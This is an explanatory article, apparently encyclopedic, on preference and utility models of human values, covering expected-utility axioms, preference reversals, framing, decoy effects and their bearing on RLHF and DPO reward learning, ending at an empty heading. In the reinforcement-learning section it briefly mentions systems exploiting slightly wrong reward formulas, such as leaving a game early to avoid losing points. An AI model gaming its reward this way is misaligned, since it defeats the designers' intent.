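# Critiques of preference and utility models of human values, and what they mean for reward design

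## What do preference and utility models assume?

Preference and utility models represent what a person values as a ranking of options. A preference ranks two options, and a utility function assigns higher numbers to the options the person prefers. Economists developed the models to explain what consumers buy. Decision theorists use them to define rational choice when outcomes are uncertain, and machine-learning researchers use them to give AI systems goals learned from people, so that a programmer doesn't have to write a formula for those goals. In machine learning, the numbers are usually called rewards.

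Preference and utility models have critics in psychology, philosophy and computer science. Some object that people's answers change depending on how they are asked or what other options are offered. Others doubt that every pair of options can be ranked, or that behaviour alone can determine what someone values. How serious each objection is depends on what a given model assumes and what it is used for.

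### From pleasure to choice

Most nineteenth-century economists took utility to be a quantity of pleasure. On this view, a person preferred tea to coffee because tea gave her more pleasure, and how much more mattered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should study only how people rank things. Economists then came to treat preference as the basic notion and utility as a way of representing it.

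In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He introduced the term "revealed preference" for a preference that an observer infers from someone's choices. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals a preference for A over B. Under Samuelson's consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, she may not then buy B on another day when she could afford A. *Consumer Decisions and Revealed Preference* (Sakai, 2022) credits Houthakker with promoting a strong axiom after Samuelson. This axiom extends the condition to chains of choices, so a shopper who reveals a preference for A over B and B over C may not reveal one for C over A.

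Samuelson's goal, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, was to tell from a consumer's choices whether she was better off after a change in prices. Revealed preference theory therefore involved inferring what is good for someone from what she chooses from the beginning. Later economists developed the idea in several directions, and Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that the name covers a broad programme containing sharply different theories.

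### The four axioms and the theorem

A ranking of outcomes supports only ordinal utility, in which any numbers that preserve the order will do. Ordinal utility is not enough for choosing between risky options. If one coin toss leads to outcomes numbered 2 or 4 and another to outcomes numbered 0 or 5, the first looks better because its average is 3 and the second's is 2.5. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now looks better.

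Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got past this by asking about gambles as well as certainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. She can have Bangkok for certain, or a lottery ticket that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. As the chance of Cardiff rises, she reaches a point where she is indifferent between the two. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If they are set at 1 and 5, Bangkok gets 4. The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but once they are chosen, her preferences determine the remaining numbers.

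The procedure works only if her preferences hang together. The conditions they must meet are the expected-utility axioms.

| Axiom | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent | Asked about Cardiff and Bangkok, she has an answer, even if it is "equally good" |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | She ranks Cardiff over Bangkok and Bangkok over Amsterdam, so she ranks Cardiff over Amsterdam |
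| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | A 3/4 chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam, matches Bangkok |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same probability, preserves their order | She prefers "Cardiff on heads, home on tails" to "Bangkok on heads, home on tails" |

A further technical assumption is that a person treats a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries as equal to the single lottery with the same final chances. Continuity is more demanding than it looks, since it implies that she would accept some sufficiently small chance of any outcome, even death, in exchange for a modest gain. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for $10, but they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a small risk of death.

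Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The proof does not settle whether a rational person must satisfy the axioms, which is disputed.

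The result is a representation theorem, which starts with preferences and derives numbers that summarise them. Saying that the traveller prefers Cardiff *because* it has more utility therefore reverses the order of explanation. The proof does not show that she consults a quantity in her head. A separate encyclopedia article, also titled *Decision Theory*, likewise says that rational decision makers act as if they maximise expected utility and need not have the concept.

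The numbers also don't measure how much someone enjoys an outcome. A person might be indifferent between £40 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing. If nothing has utility 0 and £100 has utility 1, then £40 has utility 0.5 for her, whether each further pound pleases her less than the last or she merely dislikes gambling. The numbers can't be compared directly between people either. Two travellers may both be indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, although one would love Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. Adding up utilities across people therefore requires an assumption about how their scales compare, which the axioms don't provide.

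### What the model is for, and what a preference is

Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday. An economist might fit a utility function to his purchases and predict what he will do if the price doubles. This use of the model is descriptive and is judged by the accuracy of its predictions. A decision theorist might ask whether the purchase is consistent with the rest of his preferences. This is a question about how he ought to choose, but a limited one, because the axioms constrain how his preferences fit together and not whether they are sensible. A finance ministry might treat the price he is willing to pay as a measure of how much good the ticket does him.

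The ministry has to assume that getting what he prefers is good for him, which neither accurate prediction nor coherence can establish. Philosophers who hold that well-being consists in the satisfaction of preferences have defended versions of that assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, few of them defend it for just any preference, and most refine it first.

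"Preference" is ambiguous. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates several everyday senses, three of which matter here. The first is a disposition to choose. A waiter who asks Jill whether she would prefer the soup or the salad wants to know which she chooses. The second is a liking. When Hausman remarks that his mother prefers yellow roses to red ones, he means that she enjoys them more. The third is a judgement that one thing is better than another, as when a politician prefers one health policy to another. Her judgement may be partial, confined to ideology or electoral advantage. If it takes in every consideration she thinks relevant, it is an all-things-considered judgement, which Hausman calls a total comparative evaluation.

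A man may be disposed to buy a lottery ticket, get no enjoyment from it, and judge on reflection that he would be better off without it. A model fitted to his purchases captures only his disposition to buy, which is easy to forget when using the same model later to describe what he wants.

Which axioms seem plausible also depends on what "preference" means. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness is almost guaranteed, because a person facing two options must end up with something. Completeness is doubtful if a preference is a considered judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory asks whether anyone should be able to compare two more people in the world becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty. It is not obvious that a rational person must have a view.

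Defining preference as choice has its own problems. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone takes an apple over a banana because she wrongly believes the banana is made of wax. Her choice is not evidence that she prefers apples to real bananas. To infer judgements from choices, an observer therefore needs to know what the chooser believed, which is the kind of mental fact Samuelson had hoped to do without. A single choice also cannot distinguish a firm preference from indifference, since someone who is indifferent must still pick one option. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". The philosopher Johanna Thoma has defended it, at least for empirical economics, where the aim may be to predict aggregate behaviour rather than to understand individuals.

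### How machine learning took the model over

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. A reward function defines the score, which is usually summed over time (summing requires an assumption beyond the four axioms). Designers traditionally wrote this function by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems with this approach. It is unclear what formula would capture good conduct by a household robot, and systems exploit slightly wrong formulas, for instance by leaving a game early to avoid losing points. Researchers therefore tried to infer the reward function from people, which requires an assumption about how a person's choices relate to the underlying scores.

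The usual assumption is Boltzmann choice, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify as the most common model of human choice in the field. People choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always picking the best option. With two options and β set to 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

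P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The Boltzmann model assumes that adding a third option leaves the odds between the other two unchanged. This property, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom. Suppose three answers to a question have scores of 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Under the model, a person offered only the two best answers picks the better one with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Offered all three, she picks them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The odds between the two best are roughly 2.7 to 1 in both cases. This property is different from the independence axiom for gambles, which concerns what is mixed into a lottery rather than which options are available.

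Adding 100 to every score in the example doesn't change any answer's share, but doubling every score raises the best answer's share from 67% to 87%. The gap between two scores therefore measures how consistently people pick one item over the other, which may differ from how much they care. Nearly everyone would choose eleven dollars over ten, so the model assigns the pair a wide gap, even though the extra dollar matters little to most of them.

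Two families of methods use these models. Inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2000, searches for a reward function that would make observed behaviour likely. If a driver keeps taking the coast road when the motorway is faster, the algorithm searches for a reward function that scores the coast road higher. The method treats preferences as dispositions to choose, and it needs someone who can demonstrate the task reasonably well.

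Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks people to evaluate behaviour and does not need them to demonstrate it. Two groups independently proposed learning from such comparisons in 2011, and a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues became the standard reference. For language models, Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model, a network that assigns each answer a score, so that the Bradley-Terry formula makes those choices probable. Finally they train the language model to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

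average of [ reward − b · (divergence from the starting model) ]

Here *b* is the weight of the penalty. The best solution gives each answer its probability under the starting model, multiplied by exp(reward / *b*) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The trained model therefore makes something like a Boltzmann choice among answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses that solution in reverse, to calculate the rewards from the trained model's probabilities. An answer's implied reward is *b* times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the same question and so cancels when two answers are compared. Suppose the starting model gave answers A and B a probability of 10% each, and the trained model gives them 20% and 5%. With *b* at 1, the implied gap in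 reward is the logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and the Bradley-Terry probability that a person picks A is 80%. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. DPO needs no separate reward model, but as Raheja and Pochhi point out, it still uses Bradley-Terry to convert pairwise choices into a score for each answer. Anyone who doubts that a single score lies behind people's comparisons therefore has the same reason to doubt both methods.

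RLHF and DPO also shift the meaning of "preference". A person who compares two answers for helpfulness makes what Hausman would call a partial evaluation. Training then treats the result as covering everything the system should maximise.

### Preferentism and the alignment literature

AI alignment is the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant approach to it preferentist, and break it down into four theses:

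1. Human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system aligned with one person should act so as to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. An AI system aligned with several people should act so as to maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

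Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present these theses as a cluster of views rather than one theory, and claim only that most approaches to alignment assume two or more. They are right to be cautious, because a person can accept some of the theses without the others. An engineer can fit a Bradley-Terry model to ratings as a convenient way to smooth noisy data without believing anything in particular about rationality or the human good. But once a powerful system maximises the fitted score, the engineer is relying on something close to the third thesis, or the fourth if the ratings came from many people, whatever she believes.

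In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how far researchers rely on preference and utility models. They read 94 papers on value alignment and scored each against 13 questions, such as whether it defines values and whether it treats them as preferences or as principles. To find the papers, they started from four highly cited ones, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, sorted these by citation count and kept those in which values were a central concern. Two co-authors scored each paper. By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values, 82% let preferences stand in for values, and 87% use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly.

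The sampling raises the last two figures. All four starting papers, including Christiano's 2017 paper, belong to the line of work that produced RLHF, and papers that cite them will tend to use preferences and rewards. Smart and colleagues find the 87% unsurprising, since utility maximisation is built into RLHF. The figures are better evidence about RLHF and its offshoots up to 2024 than about alignment research as a whole.

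Agreement between the readers is another problem. Smart and colleagues report about 85% agreement overall, but the 15 rows of their table average about 70%. They also report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Finding | Share of papers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values left undefined | 79% | 75.1% | 0.221 |
| Preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.467 |
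| Utility maximisation used | 87% | 84.2% | 0.365 |
| "Thin" account of values, without social context | 66% | 52.8% | 0.239 |
| Values treated as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.133 |

Kappa is low when nearly all papers fall into one category, so it somewhat understates the reliability of the findings about preferences and utility maximisation. With raw agreement near 85%, those two figures are probably roughly right for this sample. The 79% is less reliable, since two readers of the same paper disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it defined values at all. They agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treats values as static, so the 53% deserves little weight.

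## Does the way of asking change what people prefer?

If a person has a single ranking of her options, any fair question about it should reveal the same order. She should choose the option she prefers and also put the higher price on it. In 1971, psychologists reported cases where people chose one option but put a higher price on the other, which psychologists call a preference reversal.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

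Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, looked for reversals among 261 students in three experiments. Each pair of bets consisted of a safe bet, with a high chance of a modest win, and a long shot, with a smaller chance of a larger win. The two had nearly the same expected value. One pair looked like this (players staked points, and a dollar here stands for 100 of them):

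| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36 chance of $4 | 1/36 chance of $1 | (35 × 4 − 1 × 1) / 36 ≈ $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 chance of $16 | 25/36 chance of $1.50 | (11 × 16 − 25 × 1.50) / 36 ≈ $3.85 |

The students first chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. In the first experiment, 173 students imagined owning a ticket to play the bet and named the lowest price they would accept for it. In the second, 74 students named the most they would pay to play, and Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed the answers of 66. Neither group played for money.

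The third experiment made careless answers less likely. Fourteen students each sat alone with an experimenter, gave every answer three times, and heard their first two answers before giving the final one. Then they played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. To sell a bet, a student named a price and the experimenter drew a counteroffer at random. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the price, the experimenter paid the counteroffer. Otherwise the student played the bet. This rule rewards honesty because the student's price affects whether she sells the bet but not how much she receives for it. If she values a bet at $4 but asks for $6, she misses the chance to sell it for $5.

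Students playing for small sums might still not try very hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) set up a game in a Las Vegas casino. They reported it in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, which appeared in a journal in 1973. A professional dealer ran the game, and the 44 players, seven of whom worked as dealers in the city, bought chips with their own money. Nearly all played for 5 or 10 cents a chip, but the results ranged from a win of $83.50 to a loss of $82.75.

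| Study | Prices | Stakes | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 173 students | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Second experiment, 66 students | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Third experiment, 14 students | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, 44 players | Selling | Own money | 81% | 10% |

Each percentage is a share of the times people chose that bet. In the first experiment, students marked the strength of each preference on a scale from 1 to 4. Their choices of the safe bet averaged 3.10 when they later reversed them and 3.06 when they didn't, so the students who reversed were not close to indifferent.

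The casino game also included bets on which players could expect to lose. These helped to rule out the explanation that people inflate their selling prices out of a bargaining habit or because they want to play the bet. The price of a losing bet is what a player would pay to be rid of it, so both motives would lead her to offer too little. Instead, players offered a lot to escape the long shot, which carried a large possible loss. In 85 of the 112 cases where they had chosen the long shot over the safe bet, their prices favoured the safe bet. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from winning bets because Lichtenstein and Slovic excluded 182 of the 530 pairs of answers, mostly ones in which a player had priced the long shot as if it were worth having.

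In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to eliminate preference reversals or at least reduce them, but the reversals persisted (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017, *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*). The explanations they tried to rule out included imaginary stakes and income effects, according to Collins and James (2015) in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*. An income effect would arise if players who had already won money judged later bets differently. Paying each person for one randomly selected decision avoids this, because nobody wins anything until all the answers are in.

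The selling procedure might also have caused the reversals. A random counteroffer turns every price into a lottery over further lotteries, so someone who violates the independence axiom might do best by misstating her price. Later experimenters instead let people play whichever bet they had priced higher, and reversals still occurred.

### How a trader could exploit a reversal

Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot in the example above, but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. A trader who owns both bets sells her the long shot for $6. He then offers to swap it for the safe bet, and she agrees because she prefers the safe bet. He buys the safe bet back for $3.80. He owns both bets again, and she has lost $2.20, which she would lose again each time they repeated the trades.

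Lichtenstein and Slovic described this scheme to students in the third experiment who would not give up their reversals. Of the 11 students they interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the scheme. The other two refused to change any answers and insisted that those answers reflected how they felt.

The scheme works only if the woman will buy the long shot at the price she would sell it for. People usually demand more for a bet they own than they would pay for it. If she would pay no more than $3.50 for the long shot, the trader loses 30 cents a round. So although a reversal is evidence of inconsistency, it doesn't guarantee that anyone can profit from it.

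### Rival explanations

Lichtenstein and Slovic's own explanation was overpricing. They suggested that someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. The safe bet needs only a small adjustment, from $4 to about $3.86, while the long shot needs a large one, from $16 to about $3.85. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point. Prices in the first experiment fit this account, with students pricing long shots on average $3.56 above their expected value and safe bets 7 cents below.

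The second experiment adds support because it used 49 varied pairs. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio had almost no effect on their choices (−0.03). The more the long shot's possible loss exceeded the safe bet's, the more students chose the safe bet (0.82), but this difference hardly affected their prices.

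After the casino study, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed a more general idea, response compatibility, which holds that information counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices are in money, so the size of the prize influences them most. If that is right, asking for an answer in probabilities should reduce reversals. Collins and James tested this by giving people cash and asking what chance of winning a prize would make them willing to trade the cash for a bet. They found fewer reversals than with prices.

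Another explanation is that people report their preferences accurately, but those preferences are intransitive. Someone might prefer the long shot to $3.50 for certain, $3.50 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. She would then price the long shot above $3.50 and the safe bet below it, but still choose the safe bet over the long shot. Regret theory, which economists developed in the 1980s, allows such cycles. In this theory, people give extra weight to large gaps between what they get and what they could have had. When she compares the long shot with $3.50, the largest gap is between $3.50 and the $16 she might miss by taking the certain money. When she compares the safe bet with $3.50, the largest gap is between the $1 she might lose by betting and the $3.50 she could have had.

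The remaining explanation is noise, since people often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version. Suppose a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, and makes random mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let *a* be the share of answers where both choice and price favour the safe bet, and *d* the share where both favour the long shot. Let *b* be the share of reversals in the usual direction and *c* the share in the opposite direction. The model then implies:

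p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

In the first experiment *a* was 0.085, *b* 0.425, *c* 0.031 and *d* 0.459, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can never be more than 0.25. The other two experiments also gave impossible values, so simple mistakes cannot explain the results.

Subtler kinds of noise are harder to rule out. In the working-paper version of their study, Loomes and Pogrebna (2015) describe 100 people who value the two bets equally but are more erratic about the long shot. When the alternative is a sure sum somewhat above that value, they choose the long shot 27% of the time and the safe bet only 7%. Between the two bets they choose at random. The chance that one of them prefers the long shot to the money, the money to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13%. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73,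 or about 3%. A researcher would see more intransitive choices in one direction than the other, although nobody's underlying preferences are intransitive.

### Separating the causes

In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated overpricing from intransitivity by adding a sure sum to each pair of bets. Someone might choose the safe bet over the long shot, but price the safe bet below $3.50 and the long shot above $3.50. She then chooses between each bet and $3.50. If she takes the money over the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot relative to her own choices. If she takes the safe bet over the money, she has underpriced the safe bet. If she does neither, her choices are intransitive: she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to the money, and the money to the safe bet. Li and Loomes (2022) report in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* that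 Tversky and his colleagues attributed nearly two-thirds of reversals to overpriced long shots and no more than 10% to intransitivity.

Li and Loomes find two faults with this diagnosis. It covers only people who priced one bet above the sure sum and the other below it, so it left out just under half of the reversals. It also cannot detect an overpriced safe bet.

Loomes and Pogrebna avoided both problems by asking many more questions. Their safe bet offered an 80% chance of £12, and their long shot offered a 25% chance of £50. Each of 184 participants chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and sure sums from £4 to £11, four times for each sum. Loomes and Pogrebna used these answers to infer the sum at which each person would take the bet half the time. The participants also stated the value of each bet directly four times, by moving a slider. The instructions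 avoided mentioning buying or selling.

| | Inferred from repeated choices | Stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of long shot | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Average value of safe bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| People who reversed in the usual direction | 12 | 117 |
| People who reversed in the opposite direction | 1 | 1 |

Reversals nearly vanish when both the ranking and the values come from choices, so intransitive choice explains few of them, at least for these bets. Random error explains few of the other 105 or so reversals, because Loomes and Pogrebna used the median of each person's four stated values, which should cancel out most slips. In fact, 85 people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, and still chose the safe bet all eight times.

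The stated values were also too orderly to be noise. People who put a high value on one long shot also put a high value on another (a rank correlation of 0.915). But their stated values for a long shot were only weakly related to the values inferred from their choices about the same bet (0.165). People seem to choose in one fairly consistent way and price in another. Noise may still account for the reversals that remained when people answered in probabilities, since Collins and James found that a model of noisy choice could explain them.

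Choices may be less consistent for delayed payments than for gambles. Li and Loomes applied the method of repeated choices to delayed payments, such as £1,600 in a year and a half or £2,500 in five years. People overvalued both payments relative to their choices, but the choices themselves were also substantially intransitive. The payments were imaginary, so the result needs testing with real ones. If it holds, replacing prices with choices won't always produce a consistent ranking.

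### Same question, different description

In a framing effect, people choose differently because the options are described differently, while the task stays the same, unlike in a preference reversal. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of them took the certain option, although the outcomes were the same.

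Smaller changes in the way of asking matter too. Researchers often measure how much a person values a bet by showing her a list of rising sums and noting where she switches from the bet to the money. Loomes and Pogrebna point out that the range of sums and the order of the rows both affect the answer.

### Are preferences constructed or discovered?

Many psychologists conclude that people construct preferences while answering rather than looking them up. On this view, a person asked to price a bet works out a price from whatever the question brings to mind, and a different question brings different things to mind. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students described something like this. He said he had picked the bet that was surer to produce points, but his assessment changed when he saw the long shot alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something".

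The thesis is plausible in a moderate form. People do bring something stable to the question. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants chose the safe bet instead of £4 on 92% of occasions and instead of £11 on 14%, with a steady decline in between. People also rarely pick an option that is plainly worse in every respect. But the question seems to affect how they trade one attribute against another, such as a better chance against a bigger prize. A utility function is supposed to capture these trade-offs.

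Plott defended stable preferences against this conclusion with his discovered-preference hypothesis, published in 1996. He proposed that people have consistent preferences but need experience to learn how to act on them. On this view, their first answers to an unfamiliar task are impulsive, but with practice, real incentives and market feedback, their behaviour becomes stable and fits the standard model. If he is right, the early experiments mostly recorded errors that people make when a task is new to them.

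Some evidence favours Plott. Collins and James report that James Cox and Grether reduced reversals in 1996 by having people value bets in markets with other traders. Other kinds of practice helped less. The casino players saw the result of each bet, in games lasting one to four hours, and still reversed 81% of their safe-bet choices. That doesn't refute Plott, because players learn about their luck from winning and losing at roulette, not about their inconsistency, and nobody in the casino charged them for reversing.

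Fewer reversals also don't prove that people have discovered what they want, because a trader who sees what others bid may learn the going price and repeat it. Collins and James argue that a method reduces reversals whenever its answers match people's choices better, whether or not anyone is being more rational. In their data, more error-prone behaviour sometimes went with fewer reversals. Even if Plott is right about markets, his reply covers only decisions that people make often and learn from, such as which coffee to buy, and not a choice between two operations, which a patient usually makes only once.

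### Ratings and comparisons in reward learning

Developers who learn a reward function from people can ask them to score each item on its own or to choose between two items. If both kinds of answer reflected a single ranking, the way of asking would affect only cost and precision.

Loomes and Pogrebna's participants chose the safe bet over the long shot 80% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices would score the safe bet higher by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. A model fitted to the same people's stated values would put the long shot ahead by £9.45 on average. A system trained on the choices would therefore pick the safe bet, while one trained on the stated values would pick the long shot. Collecting more data would make each model's estimates more precise without bringing the two models closer to agreement.

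Ratings and comparisons will not always conflict. In earlier work that Lichtenstein and Slovic describe, people who rated how attractive a bet was, on a scale with no units, attended mainly to the probabilities, as people do when choosing but not when setting prices. The risk of conflict is probably greatest when the rating scale resembles one attribute of the item more than the others, though whether raters of chatbot answers behave like people pricing bets would need to be tested with data from those raters. When the two methods disagree, fitting one reward function to both kinds of data won't resolve the conflict, because which item scores higher would depend partly on how many ratings and how many comparisons the developer happened to collect.

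## Do the other options on offer change what people prefer?

Choices can also change when the question stays the same but more options are added. A diner who picks chicken over fish has no obvious reason to switch to fish after learning that steak is also available. In the Boltzmann model, adding steak cannot even change the odds between chicken and fish, because the model satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

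Any Boltzmann model with a fixed score for each option must obey IIA. The model divides every option's exponential by the same total, and this divisor cancels from the ratio of two probabilities:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β · (score of A − score of B))

A new option changes only the divisor, so it can't affect the ratio between two existing options' chances of being chosen. Replacing the exponential with another formula gives the model only a little more freedom. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* describes a class of models that give each option one number and make its chance of selection rise with that number and fall with the others'. In all of these models, a new option cannot reverse which of two existing options people choose more often.

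### A bus of another colour

Suppose travellers split evenly between a car and a red bus, so the two have equal scores. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. It must have the same score as the red bus, so a Boltzmann model predicts that the car and each bus will get a third of the travellers. This would mean that a third of the drivers switch to a bus when the blue one is added. More plausibly, half the travellers would still drive and the rest would divide evenly between the buses, which changes the odds of car against red bus from 1:1 to 2:1.

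A new option takes most of its share from options that resemble it, which psychologists call the similarity effect. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), which presents several sets of axioms that lead to the Boltzmann formula, traces the problem to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960 and describes it as the main way IIA fails.

The red bus/blue bus example is consistent with stable preferences. Half the travellers may rank the car first while the other half rank both buses above it, and none of these rankings has to change when the blue bus arrives. The standard logit formula gets the example wrong because it treats the two buses as unrelated. A nested logit model corrects this by grouping similar options, so it predicts that a new bus will draw riders mainly from the old one.

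In RLHF, raters usually compare two answers at a time, and IIA places no constraint on a single pair. Problems arise when raters pick the best of three or more. An early analysis, *RLHF and IIA* (2023), used three messages, each a guess at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose 60% of raters prefer cats. Most would choose "cat" over "dog". If offered all three, the cat lovers might split evenly between "cat" and "feline", giving each 30%, and "dog" would win with 40%. A Boltzmann model fitted to those three-way choices would give "dog" the highest score, although most raters like it least. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* suggests nested models as a remedy, but reports no known work that has developed RLHF with them.

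### Decoys and compromises

Other context effects are harder to reconcile with stable rankings. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films for a camera and television sets. Two numbers described each option. One set of beers looked like this:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
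|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The target is cheaper and the competitor is better, so a student has to weigh price against quality. The decoy costs as much as the target and is worse, so nobody has a reason to buy it. But it is cheaper than the competitor, so only the target is at least as good as the decoy on both price and quality. Huber and his colleagues gave different groups different decoys and compared the target's share of choices with and without a decoy.

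Only 2% of choices went to the decoys, but the target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 9.2 percentage points. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. This increase is called the attraction effect. It was weaker within individuals. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share fell from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had simply repeated their earlier answers.

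The attraction effect violates regularity, a weaker condition than IIA. Regularity requires that adding an option never raise the share of people who choose an existing one. It holds in any population with fixed rankings, however much people disagree, because a new option can replace someone's first choice but cannot move a different existing option into first place. The travellers in the bus example satisfy regularity. If a decoy raises the target's share in otherwise similar groups, it must have changed how some people ranked the target and the competitor.

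One explanation is that the decoy makes the competitor's 20-point lead in quality look smaller by widening the range from 20 points to 30. But decoys that widened the range further worked no better, with both kinds adding about 13 points. People may instead compare options in pairs and favour the one with the clearest win. Only the target beats another option outright, because it is clearly better than the decoy.

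A 1995 meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found violations of IIA throughout but violations of regularity only when the decoy favoured the higher-quality brand. Some of the evidence for decoy effects therefore counts against the Boltzmann formula but not necessarily against fixed rankings.

In the compromise effect, adding a new option leads people to favour the option that is now in the middle. *Deviations of rational choice* describes a study by Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson in which people split about evenly between a cheap, basic camera and a mid-range one. When a third, more expensive and better camera was also on offer, about half chose the mid-range camera and about a quarter chose each of the others.

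The mid-range camera kept its share, so these rounded figures don't violate regularity. But fixed rankings could explain them only if about a quarter of the people ranked the expensive camera first, the cheap one second and the mid-range one last. Few people who want the best camera would prefer the worst to the one in between, so the expensive camera more likely changed how people weighed price against quality.

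The Boltzmann model does not account for such influences. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that, as used in RLHF, the model treats departures from the underlying reward as uniform noise rather than systematic bias. Noise averages out as a developer collects more choices, but a decoy's effect remains because it pushes people in the same direction each time.

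### Do decoys work on real products?

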